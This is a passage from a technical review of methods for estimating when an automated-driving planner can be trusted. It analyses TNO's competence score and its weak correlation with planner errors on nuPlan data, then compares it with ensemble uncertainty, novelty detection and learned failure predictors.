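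The error becomes dangerous when several vehicles are ahead. With distances in metres, five cars queuing in the automated vehicle's lane together get about 30 times the weight of a pedestrian 3 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side, who may be about to step in front of the vehicle. Multiplying the two distance terms would prevent this, because a road user would then have to be close in both directions to get a high weight.

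Another problem is that the traffic part is zero whenever the automated vehicle stands still, because v is then zero. A vehicle waiting at a crossing full of pedestrians gets the same raw value as one parked on an empty street. This problem also comes from Liu and colleagues, and it has a stronger effect in their version. They multiply the traffic part by the sum of the other two, so the complexity of any scene with a stationary vehicle is zero. Braat and colleagues average the three parts, so only the traffic part becomes zero.

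Liu and colleagues noticed a related weakness in the snapshot version of their method. Motorways dominated the fifth of scenes it ranked as most complex because vehicles drive fast there, although motorway traffic is comparatively orderly. City driving dominated the ranking from the second version, which also measures how much the conditions change over time. Braat and colleagues adopted the snapshot version because their graphs are snapshots.

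There is little evidence that either version measures how hard a scene is for a planner. Liu and colleagues tested only the version that includes changes over time, and they compared it with object detection accuracy. They divided 519 one-minute scenarios into four groups of increasing complexity and ran a detection network on each group. Accuracy generally fell as complexity rose, though the two middle groups differed little. Detecting a car in fog is a different task from deciding when to turn in front of one, and they name planning as future work.

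### Competence

The final formula combines the two scores:

Competence = Coverage × (1 − Complexity)

A planner gets a high score where it has many examples and the scene is simple. The table gives scores for three scenes, using an illustrative n of 2,000. The count for the busy intersection comes from the Singapore data and is for the combination with the highest complexity values, in which the vehicle is on an intersection, approaching one and on a straight road, with other vehicles ahead and behind. The highest complexity Braat and colleagues observed was about 0.55. The count for the straight road and the complexity of the two quiet scenes are assumptions. The roundabout count is generous because it includes all 287 scenes of driving on a roundabout, as if they belonged to one combination.

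| Scene | Count | Coverage | Complexity | Competence | Limit with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy intersection | 1,518 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Quiet straight road | 20,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Quiet roundabout | 287 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The roundabout has a low score because the planner has too few examples of it, and engineers can fix that by recording more roundabouts. More recordings help only a little at the busy intersection. Another 482 scenes would bring coverage to 1 and competence to 0.45, but further scenes would not raise the score. A planner with a million examples of the busy intersection would get the same score there as in a quiet scene for which it had only 1,000. A vehicle that switched to a fallback whenever the score fell below 0.5 would do so at every intersection this complex, no matter how much its planner had learned.

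Braat and colleagues want complex scenes to need more examples than simple ones, and up to a point the formula has that effect. To reach a competence of 0.4, a scene with a complexity of 0.1 needs 889 examples, and one with a complexity of 0.5 needs 1,600. However, n is the same for every scene, so examples beyond 2,000 don't raise the score even for the most complex scenes, which conflicts with the aim of the method.

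Braat and colleagues acknowledge that if complexity is 1, competence is always 0, even with high coverage. They write that the formula should change so that high coverage can still lead to high competence, but add that the problem did not occur in their experiments because complexity never came near 1. However, the limit of 0.45 in the table is a milder form of the same problem, and it did affect their data.

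One possible fix is to replace n with n / (1 − Complexity) in the coverage formula, so that more complex scenes require more examples, and to use the result directly as the competence score. The busy intersection would then need 4,444 examples. With 1,518 it would still score 0.34, but further examples could raise the score to 1. This would not solve the problem for a scene with a complexity of exactly 1, which would need infinitely many examples.

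Suppose moving traffic contributes 0.2 to the busy intersection's complexity of 0.55. When the vehicle stops, that contribution disappears, so complexity falls to 0.35 and competence rises from 0.34 to 0.49. When the vehicle pulls away again, competence falls back. The score is too favourable while the vehicle is standing, which is when the planner has to decide whether to pull away.

### What the counts show about nuPlan

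Even without the competence score, the counts are useful for describing the training data, most clearly for roundabouts. If each passage through a roundabout takes 10 seconds, Singapore's 287 scenes of driving on one come from about 14 passages, and Boston's 50 come from two or three. The totals of 508 roundabout scenes in Singapore and 219 in Boston are the sums of entering, driving on and leaving, so the real numbers are lower if some scenes match two of these patterns.

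Boston has less than half as many scenes as Singapore, but more with a vehicle ahead and more than twice as many on the approach to a pedestrian crossing. The busy intersection combination, the most complex one, occurs 2,544 times in Boston (3.5 per cent of scenes) and 1,518 times in Singapore (0.8 per cent). Braat and colleagues attribute this to the Boston recordings covering a more urban area. A planner trained in Singapore would therefore meet this combination about four times as often in Boston.

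About 3 per cent of the scenes in Singapore (5,457) and 2 per cent of those in Boston (1,618) match none of the nine patterns. Braat and colleagues label these scenes "unknown" and show an example in which the vehicle appears to be in a car park. nuPlan's maps mark car parks, so it should be possible to add a pattern for them.

The coverage formula applies only to scenes with at least one pattern, so it does not define coverage for unknown scenes. If the observer treated all unknown scenes as one combination, Singapore's 5,457 unknown scenes would exceed an n of 2,000 and coverage would be 1. The observer would then report full experience in places that nobody had described. If it set coverage to 0 instead, it would ignore whatever the planner had learned about car parks. Setting coverage to 0 is safer because the observer would trust the planner too little rather than too much, but the vehicle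 would then start an alternative action in every car park.

### Planned repairs

Apart from changing the competence formula, Braat and colleagues plan to add more objects and relations to the graph and to search for more patterns. This would reduce the number of unknown scenes and let the observer distinguish, for example, a red light from a green one. But every new pattern can split each existing combination in two, so going from nine patterns to 15 would raise the number of possible combinations from 511 to 32,767. The same recordings would be spread over more combinations, many with only a few scenes, and exact matching would make the planner look inexperienced in situations that differ only slightly from common ones. More patterns would work better with a measure of similarity between combinations, which is not among the planned changes.

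They also want to add time to the graph, so that it describes whole scenarios instead of snapshots. The observer could then distinguish a vehicle ahead that is braking from one that is pulling away. If the software counted each scenario once, as de Gelder and colleagues do, a long wait at a junction would no longer count as a hundred separate experiences. Their plans do not mention the distance terms in the traffic formula or its value of zero at a standstill, both of which engineers could correct without changing the graph.

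## How well the score predicts planner errors

Only one published experiment compares the competence score with a planner's errors. Braat and colleagues trained a network on driving in Singapore and tested it on scenes from Boston. Its errors were larger where the competence score was low, but the relation was very weak.

### Training in Singapore, testing in Boston

The network was Autobot, which other researchers designed to predict the motion of several road users at once. As a planner, it predicts the automated vehicle's own path. Braat and colleagues trained it with UniTraj, a software framework for trajectory prediction networks. They stopped after 68 passes through the training data, when its error on separate validation data was no longer falling.

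The observer's counts, like the planner's training data, came only from Singapore. For each test scene in Boston, Braat and colleagues computed a competence score and measured how far the network's trajectory was from the human driver's. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. They expected it to be negative, because trajectories should be accurate where competence is high and unpredictable where it is low.

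### Four measures of error

| Measure | What it measures | Correlation with competence | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average displacement error (minADE) | Mean distance between the planned and recorded positions | −0.092 | 0.0035 |
| Final displacement error (minFDE) | Distance between the last planned and last recorded position | −0.087 | 0.0059 |
| Final error with confidence (brier-minFDE) | The final error, adjusted for the network's confidence in the trajectory | −0.090 | 0.0046 |
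| Miss rate | Share of trajectories with a final error above 2 metres | −0.103 | 0.0012 |

Suppose the recorded driver covers 40 metres of straight road and the planner's trajectory follows the same line but falls steadily behind, ending 3 metres short. The average error is about 1.5 metres, the final error is 3 metres, and the trajectory counts as a miss.

The "min" in the names stands for minimum. Prediction networks usually output several candidate trajectories, each with a probability, and these measures conventionally use the candidate closest to the recorded trajectory. A network that offers both a left turn and a straight path can have a low error whichever way the driver went. But a vehicle has to choose a trajectory in advance, so its error may be larger than the minimum. The confidence adjustment usually adds (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability the network gave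 to the closest candidate, so a probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 and a probability of 0.2 adds 0.64.

The four correlations are similar partly because the measures overlap. All four measures use the same trajectories, and three depend on the final position, so the correlations are not four independent confirmations.

None of these error metrics measures danger directly. A planner that stops 3 metres before the place where the human driver stopped counts as a miss, even though stopping early may be safe. A trajectory that ends 1 metre to the side of the recorded one, in the path of a cyclist, does not count as a miss.

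### What a correlation of −0.1 means

Squaring each of these four correlations gives the share of the variation in the planner's errors that a straight-line relation with the competence score accounts for. That share is between 0.8 and 1.1 per cent.

Another way to judge the result is to pick two scenes at random and guess that the planner made the larger error in the one with the lower score. If scores and errors both followed bell curves, a correlation of −0.1 would make this guess right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Real errors are more lopsided than a bell curve, so the 53 per cent is only approximate.

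Braat and colleagues call the correlations "weak but significant", meaning that chance alone is unlikely to explain them. If competence and misses were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong as −0.103 would occur in about one in 800 experiments. This probability, the p-value, depends on the number of scenes as well as the strength of the relation, so even a tiny correlation is significant in a large enough sample.

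The paper does not state how many scenes went into the correlations, but the p-values allow an estimate. The usual significance test calculates

t = r × √((N − 2) / (1 − r²))

where r is the correlation and N the number of scenes. Each p-value corresponds to a value of t, so the formula can be solved for N. All four rows of the table give an N of roughly 1,000. This is an inference, but the close agreement between the rows makes it fairly safe. Braat and colleagues had made graphs of 72,480 Boston scenes, so the correlations seem to come from about one scene in 72. The paper does not explain how they chose them.

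With 1,000 independent scenes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation between the score and the miss rate would run from about −0.16 to −0.04. Even a correlation of −0.16 would account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the miss rate.

The scenes may not have been independent, however. A thousand consecutive scenes at half-second intervals would cover just over eight minutes of driving, and neighbouring scenes would be almost identical. If the sample contained 200 encounters with five similar scenes each, it would provide little more information than 200 independent scenes. A correlation of −0.103 would then have a p-value of about 0.15, which researchers would not normally call significant. If the scenes came from many different drives, the published p-values are sound.

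Even this weak relation meets AITHENA's indicator KPI_12, though for a different planner from the one in the project's vehicle software.

### Where misses become more common

Braat and colleagues also divided the scenes into five groups by competence, in steps of 0.2, and averaged each error measure within each group. Most values fell as competence rose. The exception was the miss rate, which increased from the group below 0.2 to the group between 0.4 and 0.6.

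A vehicle that stopped relying on the planner when the score fell below 0.2 would do so in the lowest-scoring group of scenes but keep relying on it in the middle group, where it missed more often. The average distances were still larger in the lowest group, so that group probably had fewer misses but some very large ones. For example, nine errors of 1 metre and one of 30 metres have a mean of 3.9 metres and a miss rate of 10 per cent, while five errors of 1 metre and five of 3 metres have a mean of 2 metres and a miss rate of 50 per cent.

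Complexity never exceeded about 0.55, so under the formula a score below 0.2 requires coverage below about 0.44, and a score between 0.4 and 0.6 requires coverage of at least 0.4. Almost every scene in the middle group must therefore have had higher coverage than those in the lowest group, so the planner missed more often in situations it had seen more examples of. This makes the pattern more troubling, though chance could have produced the difference if one of the groups contained few scenes.

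Braat and colleagues give two explanations for the weak correlation and the rise in misses. One is that low competence makes a planner's output unpredictable, and unpredictable output can still be right. In their low-scoring example, the planner correctly keeps the vehicle stopped behind another. This explanation doesn't account for why misses were rarer in the lowest-scoring group than in the middle one, where the output should have been more predictable.

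Stationary vehicles may explain this result. A queue at a busy intersection can have a rare combination of sub-scenes and high complexity, but a vehicle in the middle of it only has to stay where it is. If the lowest group contained many queues, its miss rate would be low because the tasks were easy. Repeating the analysis without stationary vehicles would show whether this is the cause.

Their other explanation is that the graph or the sub-scenes leave out things that affect the planner. This is plausible, but no one has added the missing context and repeated the test, so there is no evidence of how much the correlation would improve.

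### Coverage or complexity

The experiment compares only the combined score with the planner's errors, not coverage or complexity separately. Complexity alone might therefore explain the whole result.

An observer that had no information about the training data and gave every scene a coverage of 1 would have a competence score of 1 minus complexity. If planners make larger errors in complicated scenes, this score would also correlate negatively with error. But it would measure only the difficulty of the scene, regardless of what the planner had learned, so it would be the same for a planner trained in Boston.

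The vehicle's speed could also produce a negative correlation between the score and planner errors, even if the planner were equally skilled in every scene. The moving-traffic part of complexity rises with speed, so a faster vehicle near other road users gets a lower competence score. Displacement errors also tend to grow with speed. If a planner misjudges speed by 10 per cent over five seconds, it ends up 1.5 metres off at 3 metres per second and 6 metres off at 12 metres per second. Only the larger error counts as a miss, although the relative mistake is the same.

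Braat and colleagues could check much of this with their existing data by calculating separate correlations for coverage, complexity and speed. They could also compare scenes of similar complexity and speed but different coverage. If errors were still larger where coverage was low, that would be evidence that the count of past examples matters.

A more demanding check would use two planners with the same architecture, one trained in Singapore and the other in Boston. Engineers would run both on the same scenes from a third city and calculate coverage from each training set. If coverage measures experience, coverage from a planner's own training set should predict its errors better than coverage from the other set. Scene difficulty alone would not produce this difference, because a difficult scene would be difficult for both planners.

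### Left-hand and right-hand traffic

The sub-scenes do not account for which side of the road traffic uses, although this experiment combines left-hand traffic in Singapore with right-hand traffic in Boston. The difference changes the planner's task most at junctions. In Singapore, a left turn stays close to the kerb, a right turn crosses oncoming traffic, and roundabouts run clockwise. In Boston, all three are reversed. A planner that repeated a left turn learned in Singapore would cut the corner in Boston and end up in the oncoming lane.

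A high score is therefore hard to interpret in this experiment. Two of Braat and colleagues' example scenes have scores of 0.84 and 0.95. A score of 0.95 means that the scene is very simple and its combination of sub-scenes was common in Singapore, but the planner may have learned that combination only with traffic on the other side of the road. This may hardly matter on an empty straight road, but at a quiet junction the observer could report high competence even though the planner's experience is misleading there.

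Whether this happened depends on how the researchers processed the data. Mirroring one city's maps and movements before training would have put traffic on the same side in both cities, but the paper does not mention mirroring. In nuPlan's original recordings, the two cities drive on different sides, and Karnchanachari and colleagues blamed this difference for UrbanDriver's low score in Singapore. A network that receives the lanes as input may also have learned to follow them on either side, which would reduce the problem.

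If the difference affected the planner, it could have distorted the correlation in either direction. Extra errors in quiet, high-scoring scenes would weaken the correlation, so the observer might predict errors better if both cities drove on the same side of the road. Extra errors at busy junctions, which already score lower because they are complex, would strengthen the correlation for a reason unrelated to coverage.

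Engineers could also test the score by mirroring the Boston scenes left to right, running the same planner on them and comparing its errors with those on the original scenes. The observer's scores would not change, because the sub-scenes do not distinguish left from right and the complexity formula uses absolute distances. Any improvement in the planner's trajectories would show how much relevant experience the score had missed.

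### Separate tests of the observer and the planner

TNO did not test the observer with the planner in AITHENA's driving software, which came from ika, the automotive engineering institute at RWTH Aachen University. Aranjuelo and colleagues report the observer's and the planner's results in separate sections.

| Component | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Competence observer | Recorded scenes from Boston, with Autobot as the planner | Weak correlation between score and errors |
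| AITHENA's planner | Recorded examples of driving straight, turning left and turning right | Trajectories almost identical to the reference |
| AITHENA's planner with trajectory supervision | Closed-loop driving in the simulator CARLA | Stable driving, but the vehicle left its route boundaries in a left turn |
| Observer, planner and trajectory supervision together | No test in D3.3 or D6.3 | No result |

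These separate results don't show how the complete system would perform. The correlation depends on Autobot's errors, and AITHENA's planner has a different architecture and training data, and probably different weaknesses. The score also had no effect on the vehicle in the Boston test, so nobody had to choose a threshold and no module had to find a better trajectory when the score was low.

A joint test could also show whether the observer detects errors that trajectory supervision misses. The left turn would have been a good opportunity, because an observer running at the same time would have scored every moment of it. If the score had stayed high throughout, the observer would not have helped.

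AITHENA scheduled its joint tests for the end of the project. Bernhard Hillbrand, who led deployment and testing, says in the announcement of the project's *D5.2 Report on initial use case evaluation* that the report evaluates individual partners' results and that D5.3 would evaluate their joint work. The examples in the announcement come from the use cases on perception and traffic management, and it gives no result for the observer.

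D5.3, the final evaluation report, is intended as the final validation of the demonstrators against their requirements, according to *Projektergebnisse* in CORDIS, the European Commission's project database. For Use Case 3, those requirements include comparing the vehicle's driving with and without the observer. AIthena announced the report as a detailed assessment of performance indicators and the AI systems' limitations, and concluded that the project's methods are ready for use in future deployments. The announcement gives no figures for Use Case 3 and does not mention a joint test.

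Section 7.3 of D6.3, the report on lessons learned, covers Use Case 3 but does not mention the observer or a joint test. In that section, AIthena recommends developing datasets of human-like driving and defining uniform limits for AI-based driving functions, but does not recommend a minimum competence score.

### What a convincing test needs

Engineers want to know whether a low score predicts failure. A better test would compare the scores of failures and successes, with failure defined beforehand, for example as a collision or leaving the road.

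A common measure of how well a score predicts failures is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the share of all pairs of one failure and one success in which the failure has the lower competence score. A perfect observer reaches 1, and random scores give about 0.5. With misses counted as failures, the Boston correlation would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.56 if half of all trajectories missed, or 0.60 if a tenth did. These rough conversions assume that scores for hits and misses follow bell curves of equal width.

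The test should also measure how the failure rate changes when the vehicle stops using the planner in the lowest-scoring scenes. Suppose a planner fails in 100 of 1,000 scenes and engineers withhold from it the 200 with the lowest scores. Random scores would leave the failure rate at about 10 per cent. If the withheld scenes contained 60 of the failures, 40 would remain among 800 scenes and the rate would fall to 5 per cent. A perfect observer would reduce it to zero. Engineers can repeat the calculation for different numbers of withheld scenes and plot a curve showing how many they would have to withhold to reach a given failure rate.

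The competence score should also be compared with simpler predictors of planner failure, such as the vehicle's speed, the number of road users nearby, and complexity without coverage. If any of these predicts failures equally well, there is little reason to build a database of the planner's training data. Another candidate is the network's own confidence in its trajectory. The Boston experiment already used this confidence to calculate the confidence-adjusted error, so Braat and colleagues could have compared it with their score on the same scenes, but the paper does not include that comparison.

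Much of the test should take place in closed loop, where small errors can build up into failures. Engineers should use only the scores from before a failure, since a drop afterwards only confirms that something has gone wrong. A drop two seconds before the vehicle leaves its lane, for example, gives the vehicle time to react.

Finally, the test needs roads that differ from the training data in known ways, because a good planner may fail too rarely on familiar roads to show whether the observer works. AITHENA's roundabout scenario was supposed to provide such a change. Arnautovic and colleagues planned it to demonstrate how robust the planning software is in unknown contexts, but a single layout would not be enough to measure the observer's reliability.

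### Failures that could serve as test cases

A recent benchmark could supply many of the missing failures. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five planners designed for nuPlan on roads outside its four cities. They converted drone recordings from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco into 1,182 scenarios in nuPlan's format. Each has 3 seconds of history followed by 15 seconds in which the planner drives in closed loop. The drones recorded road users that a vehicle's sensors might have missed behind other objects, so the scenarios still include them when the planner leaves the recorded driver's path.

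The table compares results on nuPlan's usual validation scenarios with results in the new cities. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a serious safety violation reduces a scenario's score to 0. The progress column shows how far the planner got along the route compared with the recorded driver.

| Planner | Method | Score on nuPlan | Score in new cities | New scenarios without an at-fault collision | Progress in new cities |
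|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 93 | 48 | 89% | 50% |
| PlanTF | Imitation of human driving | 84 | 34 | 86% | 36% |
| PLUTO | Imitation with added rules | 93 | 37 | 89% | 39% |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation of human driving | 90 | 37 | 79% | 49% |
| CaRL | Trial and error in simulation | 94 | 73 | 89% | 83% |

In these tests, the other road users repeated their recorded movements and did not react to the planner. Diffusion Planner caused a collision in about 249 scenarios and completed 933 without one, which would be more than enough to calculate an AUROC. Canevaro and colleagues did not test a competence observer, but engineers could do so by converting the scenarios into graphs, comparing the graphs with counts from the planner's training data and checking whether scores were lower before the collisions. The shared data format should make this easier.

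The scenarios would be hard for TNO's observer. They include pedestrian areas and car parks, many of which would probably match none of the nine sub-scenes. They also contain far more pedestrians and cyclists than is usual in nuPlan. In one scenario, Diffusion Planner and PDM-Closed turn right into a crowd of pedestrians and cause collisions, while PLUTO and CaRL give way. The observer has no sub-scene for pedestrians, so it could react to the crowd only through complexity.

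The planners also had trouble in different cities. Diffusion Planner scored highest in Sindelfingen (49) and lowest in Munich (21.5), while PLUTO scored 12 in Sindelfingen and 46 in Munich. If both learned from the same recordings, the observer would give them identical competence scores in every scene, so it could not correctly predict the harder of these two cities for both planners.

Some failures in the benchmark don't involve a collision. Diffusion Planner sometimes stops on an empty road, and most of the planners fail to overtake parked vehicles when doing so requires using the opposite lane. A test of the observer should count these failures separately from collisions, since a planner that stays stopped causes a different problem from one that hits a pedestrian.

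The number of failures also depends on the simulator. When the other vehicles reacted to the planner, PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 37 to 63. Canevaro and colleagues relaxed some of nuPlan's default limits because the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 under them, even though their driving was mostly safe. With the new limits, they scored about 91. These choices could change how accurate an observer appears, so engineers should settle them before calculating competence scores.

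The scenarios are not fully independent. They come from overlapping 18-second windows, and each suitable vehicle in a window can serve as the automated vehicle in a separate scenario. Two scenarios may therefore show the same crossing at the same time from different positions. A careful analysis would group scenarios by recording so that one crowded crossing does not count as many separate pieces of evidence.

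The other part of the benchmark tests how planners cope when their commands are carried out inaccurately. Canevaro and colleagues added random disturbances to the vehicle's acceleration and steering, including some that lasted about half a second and gradually pushed it off course. With strong disturbances of this kind, Diffusion Planner's score on the familiar nuPlan scenarios fell from 90 to 53, while CaRL's fell only from 94 to 87. In one case, Diffusion Planner drifted out of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic. The surrounding road stays the same during such a drift, so TNO's observer would probably report much the same competence until the vehicle had left its lane.

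The new cities differ from nuPlan in several ways at once, including road layout, pedestrian density and local driving habits. Canevaro and colleagues leave separating these causes to future work. Even if a competence score predicted the failures, engineers would still need to train more copies of a planner, adding one kind of missing experience at a time, to find out whether the score was low for the right reason.

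## Other ways to estimate a planner's competence

TNO's competence score uses only the training data and the current scene. Other methods use a network's internal calculations, the planned trajectory, the camera image or the condition of the vehicle. Some assess other kinds of network, such as image classifiers, so their results apply to planning only indirectly.

### The 2021 cut-in study

Before TNO worked on planners, it assessed a network that predicts whether another vehicle is about to cut in. Paardekooper, Visser and Pauwels (2020), in *Meaningful Control of Autonomous Systems*, describe a system of three modules that run in sequence.

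The first module contains the network and a check on its inputs. The network receives measurements of each nearby vehicle, such as speed and acceleration, and the check compares each measurement with the values in the training data. For this, Comi and colleagues used kernel density estimation, which turns the training values into a smooth curve that is high where values were common and low where they were rare. If nearly all vehicles in the training data accelerated at less than 2 m/s², an acceleration of 4 m/s² gets a low value and counts as uncertain. Each measurement has its own curve, so the check misses unusual combinations of common values. For example, a speed of 120 km/h and a gap of 5 metres may each be common in the data but never occur together.

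The second module, the reasoner, builds a knowledge graph of the road users and lanes. It then applies logical rules, written by experts, that give the items two attributes, importance and doubt. Importance reflects how much risk an item poses. An entrance lane, for example, has high importance because vehicles may join from it. Doubt reflects the quality of the observations and what TNO knows about the training data. It is high for a type of vehicle missing from that data.

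The third module takes a weighted average of importance and doubt to produce one competence value. It fits a straight line to the most recent values to forecast competence two seconds ahead. If competence is below a threshold, the driver or a backup system should take over.

TNO tried the system on two scenes in the CARLA simulator. In one, a vehicle cut in at a safe distance on an otherwise empty road. Some measurements were unusual, and the input check alone would have led to a handover. The reasoner kept the competence estimate high because the vehicle was far away and the lane was clearly visible.

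The other scene resembles a real accident near Bathmen in the Netherlands, where a car on autopilot hit a truck that had changed lanes to let another truck join the motorway. In the simulation, the automated vehicle drives in the left lane beside two trucks and a motorcycle, which block its view of a third truck approaching on the entrance lane. The cut-in network's training data contained no motorcycles, and only two of the measurements were within the range of that data. The reasoner assigned low competence because doubt about the motorcycle and the importance of the entrance lane were both high.

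Both answers were the ones TNO wanted, but two answers are very little evidence. Guessing by coin toss would get both right a quarter of the time, and a method that was right in only 22 per cent of situations would do so about once in 20 attempts. TNO also designed both scenes itself and judged the answers by how risky it meant the scenes to be, without counting the network's wrong predictions.

The motorcycle scene is weak evidence for the knowledge graph because nearly all the measurements were out of range, so the input check would probably have led to a handover even without the graph. The graph changed the decision only in the easy scene, where it prevented an unnecessary handover. A better test of the motorcycle rule would repeat the easy scene with a motorcycle that moves exactly as the car did.

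Paardekooper and colleagues list the weighted average, the straight-line forecast and the fixed threshold as limitations. An average can hide a single serious doubt in a busy scene. Suppose competence is 1 minus the importance-weighted average doubt. A motorcycle has an importance of 0.9 and a doubt of 1, and four familiar vehicles each have an importance of 0.75 and a doubt of 0.1. Competence is then 0.69. Ten more familiar vehicles would raise it to 0.83, although the motorcycle is still there. The straight-line forecast can project a gradual decline, but it cannot anticipate the drop when a motorcycle first comes into view.

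### Disagreement between networks

*Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) distinguishes data uncertainty from model uncertainty. Data uncertainty arises when the situation itself is ambiguous. For example, a vehicle ahead that could turn either way is hard to predict, however many examples the network has learned from. Model uncertainty arises when the network has learned too little about the kind of situation it faces, which is closer to what TNO means by low competence.

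Engineers can estimate model uncertainty by comparing several answers to the same input. For an ensemble, they train several networks on the same data, starting from different random parameters. For Monte Carlo dropout, they train one network and run it many times, each time with a different random part switched off. Training pushes all versions towards the same answer for inputs that resemble many training examples, but the answers may spread out for inputs that resemble few.

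Suppose five networks each plan a path, and engineers compare where the vehicle would be after three seconds. The table gives each position's sideways distance from straight ahead in metres, with negative numbers for left.

| Place | Five answers | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, common in the training data | −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Roundabout, with none in the training data | −3, −2, 0, 2, 3 | 0 | 2.3 |
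| Roundabout in right-hand traffic, after training in left-hand traffic | −3.1, −3, −3, −3, −2.9 | −3 | 0.06 |

At the roundabout in the second row, the large standard deviation is a useful warning, because the vehicle should not follow the average of the five paths, which leads straight onto the central island. In the third row, the five paths are even closer together than on the straight road, but all of them enter the roundabout in the wrong direction.

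The networks in an ensemble can be wrong together because they share training data and usually a design. If one network learned behavior that does not suit the new place, the others probably learned it too. Adding a sixth network would not fix this, and it would not fix an error in the local environment model either, since every network would receive the same wrong input. Pohland and Tomlin write that dropout and ensembles generally give better confidence values for inputs like those in training, but are not sufficient for inputs that differ significantly from them.

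These methods also take more computing. Five networks need five rounds of training, five sets of parameters in the vehicle's memory and five calculations in every planning cycle. Dropout needs only one set of parameters but still repeats the calculation. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, 20 runs in sequence take 200 milliseconds, which is too slow for a planner that updates ten times a second. Running them in parallel is faster but requires more hardware.

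Filos and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied the idea directly to driving plans. Their networks learn from human drivers and can calculate how likely a human would be to drive a given plan. The uncertainty of a plan is the variance of the networks' scores:

u(y) = Var[log q(y | x; θ)]

Here y is the plan, x is the scene, θ stands for one network's parameters, and q is the likelihood that network assigns to the plan. The variance is about 0.007 if three networks give a plan log-likelihoods of −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1, and about 4.7 if they give −1, −2 and −6.

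Filos and colleagues point out that the vehicle must still act after detecting disagreement, so their planner combines the networks' scores to choose a plan. The choice can depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose plan A scores −1, −1 and −5, and plan B scores −3 from every network. Plan A has the better average, but a cautious planner that looks at the worst score would choose plan B. According to *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (2022), a survey of the field, an extended version can also ask a human expert for feedback when uncertainty is high and adapt while driving.

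Much of the other work on uncertainty concerns parts of the driving software other than the planner. *Shifts* (2021) provides 600,000 scenes from Yandex's self-driving vehicles for testing uncertainty estimates in networks that predict other road users' motion. The paper reports much room for better measures, because the uncertainty of a predicted path is harder to summarise in one value than the uncertainty of a choice between classes. Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) equipped a vehicle with an image classifier that quantifies the uncertainty of its own predictions. This can show that the vehicle may have misidentified an object, but a planner can still fail when every object is identified correctly.

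### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection compares the current input with the training data, without needing a second assessment of the plan. One common tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. It usually reconstructs images similar to its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar input. Another approach models how common different inputs were in the training data and looks for unlikely ones, much as TNO did with density curves in 2021.

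*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether a scene's unfamiliarity predicts planning errors. The study used VAD, a network that turns camera images into a trajectory, and nuScenes, a public driving dataset. It reduced numbers from VAD's internal description of each scene to 128 values and fitted a statistical model to the values from training scenes. Scenes that were unlikely under the statistical model counted as novel. A failure was a trajectory that differed from the human driver's by more than 2 metres on average, or a collision that the human driver had avoided.

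VAD failed in 1,606 of 5,119 test scenes. Novelty in the front-camera features predicted these failures no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), and novelty in VAD's bird's-eye view of the scene did little better (0.53). The same technique worked better on LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images, where the best novelty score predicted large geometric errors with an AUROC of 0.73.

The poor result for VAD is probably due largely to the test scenes. They came from the same dataset as the training scenes, so few of them can have been truly unfamiliar to the planner. The planner still failed in nearly a third of them, so many of its failures happened in fairly ordinary scenes. A novelty detector cannot catch such failures, even if it measures novelty perfectly. It might do better in a new country, but the experiment did not test that.

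The detector can also react to novelty that doesn't make the road harder to drive, such as an unusual row of buildings that greatly changes the camera image. It may overlook a missing yield line, because the image may change very little even though the planner's task changes completely.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, obtained similarly weak results with autoencoders. They studied Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia driving model that outputs a written explanation along with each trajectory. They trained two types of autoencoder on 125,969 camera images and tested them on 100 of the model's plans, nine of which human annotators had labelled unsafe. The first autoencoder flagged three of the nine and raised 16 false alarms. The same number of alarms raised at random would have caught about two. The second flagged none of the nine and raised three false alarms. On 15 unsafe plans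 from scenes that the researchers had picked for being hazardous or unusual, the first flagged only one and the second only two.

An autoencoder that receives only the camera image cannot distinguish a good plan from a bad one for the same image. TNO's score has this limitation too.

### Learning to predict failures

Engineers can also train a second network to recognise scenes where the planner fails. They run the planner on recorded scenes, label each result as a success or failure, and train the second network on these labels. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with RiskMonitor, which estimates the risk of a collision from a planner's internal representations. They tested it on recorded data with four planners and in a closed-loop simulator with two of them, including VAD.

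Advani and colleagues tested whether a predictor needs access to the planner's internals. They trained one predictor on 512 numbers from inside VAD and another on only 24, which covered the vehicle's own state, the navigation command and VAD's planned trajectory. The table shows each predictor's AUROC for different definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | VAD's internal numbers | Vehicle state, command and trajectory |
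|---|---|---|
| Average error above 2 metres, or a new collision | 0.844 | 0.900 |
| Average error above 2 metres | 0.868 | 0.924 |
| Sideways error above 1 metre after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 |
| Final direction wrong by more than 10 degrees | 0.910 | 0.922 |
| Planned path within 1 metre of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 |
| Planned path touches the road boundary where the human's did not | 0.780 | 0.818 |

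The simple predictor was better or about as good in every row. When Advani and colleagues gave a predictor both sets of numbers, it did not clearly improve on the simple one. This helps a carmaker that buys its planner from a supplier, because the carmaker can observe the vehicle's speed and the planned trajectory without access to the planner's internals.

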